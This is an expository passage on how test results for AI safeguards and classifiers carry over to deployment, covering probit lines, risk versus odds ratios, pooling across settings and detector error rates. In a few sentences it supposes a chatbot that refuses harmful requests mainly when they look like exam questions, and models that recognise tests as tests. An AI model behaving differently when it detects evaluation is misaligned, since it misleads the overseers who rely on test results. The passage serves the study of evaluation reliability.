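
| Classifier | Failures, original test | Failures, new test | Rise in points | Rise in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet | 4.1% | 10.3% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
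| cuda-convnet | 11.5% | 22.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| Random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The other models' results can be forecast from the Wide ResNet's alone, by adding its shift on the probit scale to their original scores. This gives 4.7% for PyramidNet and 27.8% for random features, both within a percentage point of the actual results. Assuming a constant rise of 6.2 points would give 7.8% and 20.6%, and assuming a constant ratio would give 4.0% and 36.2%.

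To explain the line, Recht and colleagues use a model much like item response theory. A classifier with skill $s$ labels an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy on the whole test is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

On the probit scale, accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill, so models' accuracies on two tests fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. The line's slope is $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}/\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}$, where $\sigma_1$ is for the original test and $\sigma_2$ is for the new one. The slope is 1, and the shift is the same for every model, only if difficulty varies equally in both tests.

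Suppose the average case in deployment is two units easier than in the test, and difficulty has a standard deviation of 1 in both. A model with average skill fails on 50% of cases in the test and 7.9% in deployment. A model with one more unit of skill fails on 24.0% and 1.7%. Both models improve by 1.41 probits from the test to deployment. But if the standard deviation in deployment is 2, they fail on 18.6% and 9.0% of cases there, and improve by 0.89 and 0.63 probits. Unequal shifts like these matter for chatbots because ordinary traffic may contain a huge number of easy requests and a few very hard ones. Such a mixture might not resemble a normal distribution, and Recht and colleagues offer their model only as an illustration of how a linear relationship could arise.

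A further experiment supports their emphasis on difficulty. They made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, varying how many paid workers had to agree that an image showed the named object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the set with the least agreement, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the most. All three sets had correct labels, so a minor choice in selecting images changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

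*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same pattern across more than 3,000 trained models, using tests that included satellite images from later years and photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. A straight line on the probit scale explained 99% or more of the variation between models for several CIFAR-10 variants and for the new ImageNet test, and 98% for the satellite images. Older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same CIFAR-10 lines as neural networks. For the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, which explained 88% of their variation, while models trained from scratch followed another, which explained only 54%.

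Researchers draw these lines by running many models in both settings, so a single test can't produce one. A developer would need deployment results for several earlier models. If the new model was trained differently, it might fall on another line, as the pretrained wildlife classifiers did.

### Exceptions and reversals

The relation did not hold for Camelyon17, a medical dataset in which models look for tumours in images of tissue. Miller and colleagues trained models on slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another, where staining and imaging differed. Models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals were between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate at the new one. Adding certain kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation.

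Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. They took ten neural networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, longer retraining raised accuracy at the original hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern was much clearer with another training method, which pushes models to rely on different features. They also found this reversal, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

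A reversal can happen when a cue helps in one setting and misleads in another. If cows usually stand on grass in the training photographs, relying on grass makes a classifier more accurate on those photographs but less accurate on photographs of cows at the beach. A chatbot could have a similar problem with the cues that allow models to recognise tests. If it refused harmful requests mainly when they looked like exam questions, relying more on that cue would raise its test score without improving how it responds to users.

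Earlier researchers may have missed reversals because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling pattern disappeared and they saw a vertical line, with similar familiar-data scores but widely varying scores at the new hospital. Other work found departures of different shapes:

- *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) varied training settings more widely and found that probit plots were not necessarily straight.
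- *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped relation between scores on different subgroups when the data contained misleading cues.
- *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relation can turn almost inverse when models memorise wrong labels and the data contain many irrelevant features.

These cases do not show how often the line fails in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a new dataset exposes a model's reliance on misleading cues, and proves that the line disappears under those conditions. Its audit of leading datasets found that most still show the line. The paper concludes that most of these datasets are unsuitable for testing reliance on misleading cues, though defenders can read the same result as evidence that the line is common.

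A line that fits the average results well can still hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the positive relation can result from pooling very different examples. In one case, described in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models for reading chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, though their average scores there were still high. A forecast could therefore get the average score right and still be wrong for most patients.

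### Language models and agents

The evidence from language models is mixed. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that average benchmark scores correlated highly with average human ratings, but ratings for language assistance and open question answering were unrelated to most benchmarks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy with how consistently they answered reworded versions of the same questions. The correlation was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters but −0.51 among smaller models, so a trend fitted to one group would give wrong predictions for the other.

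Success on one new test may also be a poor predictor of success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They measured accuracy on the training dataset's own test and on seven other datasets at many points during training. Models that get better at the task tend to improve on all the datasets, so the researchers used the score on the familiar test to predict each outside score, then subtracted that prediction from the actual score. They then checked whether a model that beat the prediction on one outside dataset also beat it on another.

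No general pattern emerged. Some pairs of datasets had positive correlations and others negative, and the sign for the same pair could change from one model to another. The largest OPT model, trained on the SNLI dataset, scored 96.1% on it, 86.0% on the similar MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. The experiments cover one task and older models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the details may not apply to current systems. But they illustrate the risk of measuring the shift between two tests and assuming that the shift to deployment will be the same.

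Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested something close to the constant-step assumption on AI agents. They analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks, using an extended Rasch model. This treats the log-odds of success as a sum of effects for the task, the AI model and the *scaffold*, the software that gives the AI model tools and turns its output into actions. The sum also includes interactions, such as an extra advantage for one AI model with one scaffold. If all interactions were zero, changing the scaffold would shift every AI model's log-odds of success by the same amount.

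The interactions were large on some benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. A developer who tests a model with one scaffold and deploys it with another therefore can't count on a common shift. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model rankings by less than 0.1.

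Their results also partly support the view. The analysis gives each model a single ability score in log-odds, after accounting for tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues compared the ranking by ability with rankings on four benchmarks they had left out, measuring agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. Agreement averaged 0.79 for the ability scores and 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark results. Three of these comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the estimates are rough. Something about a model's ability seems to carry over, but Hardy and colleagues found that actual scores were much less reliable than rankings. A developer can use a ranking to help choose a model, but also needs to know the size of the shift to forecast failures.

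The GPT-5.4 results from the start of this reference show how much that shift can vary. Between OpenAI's challenging prompts and real use, the model's log-odds of failure fell by 4.2 for sexual content and 7.3 for violence. Applying the violence shift to the test rate for sexual content would predict about 5 failures per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 110. The shift also varies on the probit scale, from 1.6 to 2.7 probits. These results compare different categories for one model, and the view is more likely to hold across several models within the same category.

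### Projecting a safeguard's benefit

For a safeguard, the constant quantity is one of the four measures introduced earlier. Let $p_0$ be the baseline risk in the new setting and $p_1$ the failure rate with the safeguard. Keeping each measure at its value from the test gives a different forecast:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{constant risk difference:}\quad & p_1 = p_0 + \text{RD} \\
\text{constant risk ratio:}\quad & p_1 = p_0 \times \text{RR} \\
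\text{constant odds ratio:}\quad & \frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times \text{OR} \\
\text{constant success ratio:}\quad & p_1 = 1 - (1-p_0) \times \text{SR}
\end{aligned}
$$

In the running example, where the failure rate falls from 40% to 10%, the four values are −30 points, 0.25, one sixth and 1.5. Each column below gives the failure rate with the safeguard if one of these values stays constant.

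| Baseline risk | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | impossible | 2.5% | 1.8% | impossible |
| 1% | impossible | 0.25% | 0.17% | impossible |

At a baseline failure rate of 80%, the forecasts range from 20% to 70%. At a baseline of 1%, a constant risk difference would imply a failure rate of −29%, and a constant success ratio would imply that 148.5% of cases succeed. Only the risk ratio and the odds ratio give usable forecasts there, of 250 and 168 failures per 100,000 cases respectively, down from 1,000.

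When failures become very rare, those two forecasts differ by a factor equal to the success ratio in the test, because the odds ratio always equals the risk ratio divided by the success ratio (here 0.25/1.5). This factor is only 1.5 in the running example. The choice of measure matters most for tests designed to provoke failures, where the factor can be much larger. If a harsher test had found that the safeguard lowered failures from 90% to 10%, successes would have risen ninefold. At a baseline of 1%, a constant risk ratio would then predict 111 failures per 100,000 cases, and a constant odds ratio would predict only 12.

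A fifth possibility is a constant shift on the probit scale, though medical statisticians rarely use it for this purpose. In the running example, it predicts 43% at a baseline of 80%, which is fairly close to the odds ratio's prediction. At a baseline of 1%, it predicts 0.04%, less than a quarter of the odds ratio's prediction.

### The case for each measure

The risk ratio is easy to use because one only has to multiply the baseline risk by a single number, and if the safeguard reduces risk, the result is always a valid probability. According to *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* (Wang, Boissel and Nony, 2009), doctors generally accept that a treatment's risk ratio stays constant, so its absolute benefit is proportional to the patient's risk. Clinical guidelines commonly apply one risk ratio to several baseline risks to show what low-risk and high-risk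 patients can expect.

Drugs for high blood pressure illustrate the appeal of this view. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) uses published data on two groups of patients. Without treatment, the risk of a stroke within five years was 1.5% in the first group and 20% in the second. The risk ratio was 0.6 in both groups, but treatment lowered the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first and 8 in the second. Doctors therefore had to treat about 167 patients in the first group to prevent one stroke, but only 13 in the second. A doctor who knew the ratio from one group could have predicted the benefit in the other from its untreated risk. One example can't establish a general rule, and a later section compares the measures across many trials.

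Critics object that the risk ratio depends on an arbitrary choice between counting failures and counting successes. The safeguard in the running example cuts failures by three quarters and raises successes by half. Both statements are true at a baseline of 40% failures, but they cannot both hold at 80%, where the first implies 20% failures and the second 70%. A constant risk ratio can also predict impossible rates when an intervention does harm. If an intervention doubles failures from 10% to 20%, the same ratio predicts 120% failures at a baseline of 60%.

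The odds ratio avoids both problems. Counting successes instead of failures only inverts it, so the forecast is the same either way. It also gives a valid probability at every baseline between 0% and 100%. The epidemiologist Suhail Doi and colleagues argued for the odds ratio over the risk ratio in papers published in 2020 and 2022. Colnet and colleagues find that opinions and guidelines on this choice diverge widely.

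Symmetry and valid probabilities don't show that real treatments have constant odds ratios. Wang and colleagues tried to supply a reason from pharmacology. They assume that the log-odds of a bad outcome rise or fall in a straight line with some biological quantity, such as blood pressure:

$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E.$$

Here $R$ is the patient's risk and $E$ is the biological quantity. A given dose of a drug changes $E$ by the same amount whatever the patient's starting value. Subtracting the equation without the drug from the equation with it removes $\beta_0$ and the starting value, leaving a difference in log-odds equal to $\beta_1$ times the drug's effect on $E$. This difference is the same for every patient.

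With one set of values from the simulations, the odds ratio is 0.13. Patients with baseline risks of 30%, 60% and 90% then have risks of about 5%, 16% and 54% with treatment. Risk falls most in the middle group, by 44 percentage points, compared with 25 in the lowest-risk group and 36 in the highest. If the risk ratio were constant instead, the absolute reduction would always be largest for the patients at highest risk.

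The derivation makes the assumption of a constant shift in log-odds explicit but doesn't confirm it, because Wang and colleagues built it into the model by choosing the logistic equation and a drug effect that is the same for everyone. They acknowledge that their assumptions may fail, for instance when a drug's effects are irreversible, and that a constant risk ratio may be adequate for most patients at low or moderate risk. When they add a second, independent mechanism by which the drug does harm, low-risk patients are worse off with the drug, which a single odds ratio favoring the drug can't describe.

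The success ratio seems a poor choice for the running example, but it suits some cases. In *Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?* (1958), the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps asked whether a trial should compare failures or successes. Her answer was to compare failures if the treatment prevents bad outcomes, since it can only help people who would otherwise have one. If the treatment causes bad outcomes, it can only harm people who would otherwise have been fine, so the trial should compare successes.

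Colnet and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with Russian roulette. Suppose, by analogy, that a faulty filter spoils one in six of the replies that would otherwise have succeeded and changes nothing else. The success ratio is 5/6 at any baseline. If 1% of replies fail without the filter, 17.5% fail with it, so the risk ratio is 17.5. If 40% fail without it, 50% fail with it, and the risk ratio is only 1.25. Applying the first risk ratio to the second setting would predict a failure rate of 700%. Sheps's rule is harder to apply to a safeguard that both prevents and causes failures, so some writers count the two effects separately.

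The risk difference has a stronger theoretical case than the projection table suggests. It measures the change in the number of failures, which is usually what a decision depends on. Colnet and colleagues prove that it is also easier to carry over in one respect, because an analyst who reweights results to a new population needs to adjust only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect in percentage points, not those that change only the baseline risk. For outcomes that either happen or don't, however, the result holds only over part of the range of baseline risks. A safeguard that prevents 30 failures per 100 cases can't do so where only one case in 100 would fail without it.

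### Why combining groups changes the odds ratio

An odds ratio can be the same in every group but different when the groups are combined. Suppose testers run 1,000 easier cases and 1,000 harder cases, each with and without a safeguard.

| Cases | Failures without safeguard | Failures with safeguard | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easier | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| 1,000 harder | 800 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
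| All 2,000 | 1,200 | 500 | 0.42 | 0.222 |

The odds ratio is one sixth (0.167) in both groups but 0.222 overall. Bias can't explain the difference, because the testers ran the same cases both times. Statisticians call a measure *collapsible* if its overall value is always a weighted average of its values in the groups. Any weighted average of one sixth and one sixth is one sixth, not 0.222, so the odds ratio is non-collapsible.

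The risk ratio is collapsible. Its overall value of 0.42 is the average of the two group values, 0.25 and 0.50, weighted by the number of failures each group had without the safeguard. If the risk ratio is the same in every group, the overall ratio also has that value, and a mix shift does not change it.

Non-collapsibility comes from the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. A one-logit step changes the probability a lot in the middle of the range but only a little near the ends, so averaging over cases at different points on the curve makes the overall step look smaller. The same thing happens in Recht and colleagues' model of image classifiers, where one unit of skill corresponds to only 0.71 probits on a test whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 1. If the safeguard's effect on an individual case is a constant step in log-odds, the odds ratio from nearly any test will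 understate that effect, because testers can rarely sort cases perfectly by difficulty.

Defenders of the odds ratio reply that this is a fact of arithmetic, not an error. The value 0.167 describes cases of similar difficulty, while 0.222 describes this particular collection. They recommend applying the odds ratio within each group, converting the results to failure rates and only then taking an average. They warn against expecting the overall odds ratio to carry over to a different mix of cases.

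The reply is sound, but it makes the method more demanding. Non-collapsibility hardly matters when failures are rare in every group, but it can matter when they are rare only overall. Suppose 2% of cases in a deployment have a baseline risk of 40% and the other 98% have a baseline risk of 0.2%, for an overall risk of about 1%. Applying the odds ratio of one sixth within each group gives a failure rate of 0.23% with the safeguard. Applying it directly to the overall 1% gives 0.17%, which understates the failure rate by more than a quarter. To get the right answer, the developer must know how common the risky cases are and how often they fail without the safeguard, which is the same information that reweighting required.

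## The view that results from several settings can be pooled

A developer who has tested a safeguard in six settings can see how much its effect varies, while one who has tested it in only one has to assume that some measure of the effect stays the same elsewhere. People who favour pooling treat the tested settings as a sample from a larger population of settings. They use the average effect as their best guess for the next setting, and the spread around that average to estimate how far off the guess might be.

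Medical statisticians call this kind of pooling meta-analysis and use it to combine drug trials from different hospitals. They still have to choose a scale, usually the logarithm of the odds ratio or the risk ratio, so pooling does not determine which measure is most stable. But it lets them estimate how much the effect varies instead of assuming it is constant.

### Why the counts should not be added

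Combining several tests by adding up all the failures and all the cases can give the wrong answer even about whether a safeguard helps, as in this hypothetical example.

| Setting | Failures without safeguard | Failures with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Low-risk | 10 of 500 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Sum | 30 of 550 (5.5%) | 151 of 600 (25.2%) |

The safeguard lowers the failure rate in both settings, but appears to more than quadruple it when the results are pooled. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because the high-risk setting supplied 83% of the cases with the safeguard and only 9% of the cases without it. Real data could easily look like this, because companies have reason to switch a safeguard on where they expect trouble.

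The remedy is to compare cases with and without the safeguard within each setting before averaging the comparisons. Here the odds ratios are 0.64 in the high-risk setting and 0.49 in the low-risk one. Both are below 1, so any weighted average favours the safeguard.

### Common-effect and random-effects models

A *common-effect model* assumes that the true effect is the same in every setting and that the estimates differ only by chance. Precise estimates should then count for more. If $y_i$ is the log odds ratio measured in setting $i$ and $v_i$ is its sampling variance, the pooled estimate is

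$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i}.$$

The sampling variance of a log odds ratio is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts (failures and successes, with and without the safeguard). In the high-risk setting this is 1/20 + 1/30 + 1/150 + 1/350, or 0.093. In the low-risk setting it is 1.11, mostly because there was only one failure with the safeguard. The high-risk setting therefore gets 92% of the weight. The pooled odds ratio is 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 1.12.

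A *random-effects model* allows each setting to have its own true effect. It usually assumes that these effects follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The variance between settings, $\tau^2$, measures heterogeneity, and the weights become $1/(v_i + \tau^2)$. If $\tau$ were 0.5 in the example, the high-risk setting's share of the weight would fall from 92% to 80%, because a large test estimates the effect in its own setting precisely but still covers only one setting.

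To estimate $\tau$, statisticians compare the spread of the results with the spread that chance alone would produce. Suppose the measured log odds ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. If each has a standard error of 0.1, nearly all of that spread reflects real differences between settings, but if each has a standard error of 0.5, chance could account for all of it. With only two or three settings, the estimate is very rough, and an estimate of zero is weak evidence that the effect is constant.

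### The range for a new setting

Suppose testers have measured a safeguard's effect in six settings. The average log odds ratio is −1.2, with a standard error of 0.25, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The average corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.30, with a 95% interval from about 0.18 to 0.49 (−1.2 ± 1.96 × 0.25 on the log scale), so the safeguard very probably helps on average.

That interval describes the average of the population. A developer about to deploy the safeguard needs a *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting is expected to fall. It has to include the variation between settings as well as the uncertainty about the average:

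$$-1.2 \pm 2.776 \times \sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.25^2} = -1.2 \pm 1.55.$$

The multiplier comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the number of settings minus two. It is larger than 1.96 because six settings give only a rough estimate of the spread. The resulting odds ratios run from about 0.06 to 1.4. Some of these values are above 1, so the six tests do not rule out harm in the next setting. On the same assumptions, the chance of harm there is about 5%.

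At a baseline risk of 1%, the best guess would be 303 failures per 100,000 cases with the safeguard, compared with 1,000 without it. The prediction interval runs from 64 to 1,416.

Testing more settings helps only to a limited extent. With 60 settings and the same $\tau$, the interval for the average odds ratio would shrink to between 0.26 and 0.35, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.11 to 0.83. Harm would look unlikely, but the developer still couldn't say whether the safeguard would remove most failures or only a few.

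Adding more cases to the same settings helps even less, because it reduces only sampling error. Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern for rankings of AI agents. They projected, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably an evaluation would rank models on diverse tasks. Tasks from a single benchmark gave a reliability of about 0.44, while the same number of tasks spread over nine benchmarks gave 0.75. A model may be unusually good at one benchmark, and more tasks from that benchmark would only measure this advantage more precisely.

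### When the next setting belongs to the same population

Pooling assumes that the six settings and the deployment are *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling their labels would not change what one expects from them. The effects may differ, as long as nobody can tell in advance which will be larger or smaller.

Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, apply this idea to questions within a benchmark. They start from a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If a sequence could continue forever and its order carries no information, its members behave like independent draws from one unknown distribution. Uncertainty about that distribution affects every draw, so averaging more draws cannot remove it.

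In one illustration, a benchmark has 2,000 questions and an underlying success rate that averages 50% but varies with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The usual formula for independent questions gives a standard error of 1.1 points, but the score's actual standard deviation is about 5.1 points, nearly all of it due to variation in the underlying rate. When a random subset of the questions is compared with the full benchmark, the uncertainty about the underlying rate cancels because it affects both scores equally. A random subset can therefore give a good estimate of a model's score on the whole benchmark, but it gives little information about the model's score on a different one.

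A deployment breaks exchangeability when the developer knows something about it that should change the forecast. If all six tests used hostile requests with baseline risks between 20% and 60%, and the deployment has a baseline risk of 0.1%, nobody would treat it as another draw. A prediction interval from those tests could be badly wrong, since it reflects only how much hostile tests differ from one another. The same applies if the model can recognise all six tests as tests. Analysts can sometimes restore exchangeability by adding the known difference to the regression, as the next section does with baseline risk, but this requires the tested settings to vary on that factor.

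Hardy and colleagues explicitly treat benchmarks as draws from the population of contemporary agent evaluations. They warn that results which transfer to similar tasks may not transfer to all real-world uses.

### Partial pooling

So far the aim has been to predict an untested setting. Pooling can also improve the estimate for a setting with only a little data. One could use that setting's own result and ignore the others, or use the overall average and ignore the setting. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that depends on how much data the setting has. For known $\mu$ and $\tau$, the estimate is

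$$\tilde\theta_i = B_i\, y_i + (1 - B_i)\,\mu, \qquad B_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v_i}.$$

For the safeguard with an average log odds ratio of −1.2 and a $\tau$ of 0.5, a small seventh test that finds no effect, with a standard error of 1, gets a weight of only 0.2. The combined estimate is then −0.96, an odds ratio of 0.38. If a large test with a standard error of 0.1 had found the same result, its weight would be 0.96 and the combined odds ratio would be 0.95.

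Partial pooling is sensible if the small test probably missed the effect by chance. If the seventh setting really is different, partial pooling hides the problem until that setting has enough data to outweigh the average. A developer who has a specific reason to expect the safeguard to fail there should not let results from the other six settings override the small test's result.

In practice, $\mu$ and $\tau$ are unknown. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* estimates them together with the effect in each setting. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the results. It produces *credible intervals*, ranges that contain the true value with a stated probability if the model and prior are right.

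Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply hierarchical models to AI evaluations in *HiBayES* (2025). Their models can represent repeated attempts at a question, questions within a subject, and subjects within a domain. In one example, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, so an average over all the questions would give reasoning 84% of the weight. The hierarchical model instead gives each domain its own log-odds of success and assumes that both come from a shared distribution.

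The domain averages were similar to the ordinary averages, but the Bayesian intervals were much wider than the standard errors. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the standard errors are too narrow and could make people overconfident. Part of the difference in width arises because their Bayesian intervals cover 95% of the probability, while one standard error on either side covers about 68%.

The prior in their example puts 95% of its weight on standard deviations between domains of less than about 0.2 logits. Two domains provide little information about how much domains vary in general, so a forecast for a third would depend heavily on the prior. A developer who uses such a model for prediction should try several priors and report whether the interval changes.

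### Rare failures and zero counts

The formulas for pooling log odds ratios cannot be used when a setting has no failures on one side of the comparison. If 4 of 10,000 cases fail without a safeguard and none of 10,000 fail with it, the odds ratio is zero and its logarithm is undefined. A common fix is to add 0.5 to all four counts, which gives an odds ratio of 0.11. Adding 0.1 instead gives 0.024, and the data provide no reason to prefer either number.

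Adding 0.5 to each count can distort the result even more when the two groups differ in size. Suppose a setting has no failures in 1,000 cases without the safeguard and none in 100 cases with it. After the addition, the odds ratio is 10, which suggests that the safeguard causes failures. One such setting has little influence because its standard error is very large. But pooling twenty of them with a common-effect model gives an odds ratio of 10 with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 24. This looks like strong evidence of harm, even though there were no failures in any of the 22,000 cases.

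A *binomial mixed model* avoids the problem by working with the counts themselves. It gives each setting its own baseline risk and its own effect:

$$\text{logit}(p_{i0}) = \alpha_i, \qquad \text{logit}(p_{i1}) = \alpha_i + \theta_i, \qquad \theta_i \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \tau^2).$$

Here $p_{i0}$ and $p_{i1}$ are the failure rates in setting $i$ without and with the safeguard. The model calculates how probable the observed counts would be for different values of these rates, so a count of zero needs no special treatment. A system with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of having no failures in 100 cases. Zero failures in 100 cases is therefore compatible with a wide range of rates, and a setting with no failures with or without the safeguard adds almost nothing to the estimate of the safeguard's effect.

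Hardy and colleagues modelled agents' individual successes and failures directly for a similar reason. Approximations based on the normal distribution are particularly misleading when rates are close to 0% or 100%. They also used priors to keep the estimates of variation stable at those rates, but they warn that a prior can produce an estimate even when the data barely support the comparison.

Even a binomial model can be too simple if tasks vary more than it allows. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary describes results from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, where some tasks were always solved and others never were. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success probability vary, fitted these results better than a binomial one. Safety tests may have the same problem if a few prompts almost always cause failures and the rest almost never do.

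Rare failures also affect how long to keep testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool that stops an evaluation once a hierarchical model's credible interval is narrow enough. Pilditch tried it on nine evaluations with about 2,000 planned trials each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method assumes that observations within each group are exchangeable, and it requires the questions to be in random order.

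A stopping rule suited to typical scores can be far too loose for rare failures. The rule in these evaluations required an interval less than 5 percentage points wide. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, the tool by default requires an interval five times narrower, but that 1-point limit is still ten times a rate of 0.1%. Pilditch examined this stricter requirement separately, but none of the nine evaluations triggered it, since the lowest score was about 5%.

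The adjustment also applies only to low scores. If a developer records safe replies as successes, a model with 99.9% safe replies has a high score, and the tool makes no adjustment for the 0.1% that are unsafe. Recording failures as the event of interest would solve this.

### Pooling a detector's two error rates

Detectors require a different kind of pooling because their performance involves two numbers, the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Averaging precision across tests makes little sense because precision changes with the share of attacks in each test. The two rates are better candidates, but both rise when a team lowers the threshold, so averaging them separately ignores how they vary together.

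Johannes Reitsma and colleagues proposed a solution for medical tests in 2005. Their *bivariate model* puts both rates on the log-odds scale and treats each setting's pair as a draw from a joint normal distribution. In the notation used earlier for the detection rate $d$ and the false-positive rate $f$,

$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{logit}(d_i) \\ \text{logit}(f_i) \end{pmatrix} \sim \text{Normal}\left( \begin{pmatrix} \mu_d \\ \mu_f \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_d^2 & \rho\sigma_d\sigma_f \\ \rho\sigma_d\sigma_f & \sigma_f^2 \end{pmatrix} \right).$$

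The correlation $\rho$ can improve a forecast for deployment. When attacks are rare, a developer can estimate the false-positive rate fairly easily by reviewing flagged sessions, since nearly all sessions are harmless. The detection rate is much harder to measure because it requires finding the attacks that the detector missed.

Suppose earlier tests had a typical detection rate of 80% and a typical false-positive rate of 5%. Both varied with a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, and their correlation was 0.6. In deployment, the false-positive rate is 1%, which is 1.65 logits below its typical value. The expected detection rate is therefore 0.6 × 1.65, or 0.99 logits, below its own typical value, which makes it 60% instead of 80%. Even if all these parameters were known exactly, the 95% range for the detection rate would run from about 30% to 84%.

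An extension of the model adds a third variable, prevalence, which is the medical term for how common a disease is. For attack detectors, this would be the share of sessions that are attacks. If detection rates were higher in tests with more attacks, the extended model would predict a lower detection rate in settings where attacks are rare.

This extension uses base rates directly, but it can only be fitted to the range of attack shares in the test sets. Applying a trend from test sets like those Abbasi and colleagues audited to a setting with one attack per thousand sessions would be a large extrapolation. Test designers also choose the share of attacks, so a correlation with that share might reflect their other choices, such as the difficulty of the attacks.

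### A pooled effect that hides opposite effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports an unusually large test of how much an effect can vary between AI settings. Gringras gave six models questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. The benchmarks cover social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinion), and whether a model refuses the right requests. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers.

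Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Each scaffold received nearly the same questions as the direct test, so combining the counts could not cause a reversal like the one in the hypothetical example. The pooled figure is still an average weighted by the number of questions in each benchmark, and Gringras recommends treating it only as a summary index.

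The effect differed greatly between benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered the score for misconceptions by 19.3 points, left the sycophancy score almost unchanged (+0.4 points), and raised the score for refusals. It also differed between models:

| Model | Safe answers without scaffold | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 points |
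| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 points |

If we treat these six changes as draws from a population and ignore the fairly small sampling error in each, a rough prediction interval for a seventh model runs from −29 to +15 points. Gringras reports an interval under 2 points wide because it describes the average effect for the models and benchmarks he tested. On sycophancy alone, where the overall change was close to zero, Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8.

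A pooled result of "no difference" can hide just as much variation between settings. Another scaffold adds a critic, a second copy of the model that reviews the answer. It lowered the overall score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for calling two results equivalent. But the critic raised the misconceptions score by 4.1 points and lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the text contained enough information to answer.

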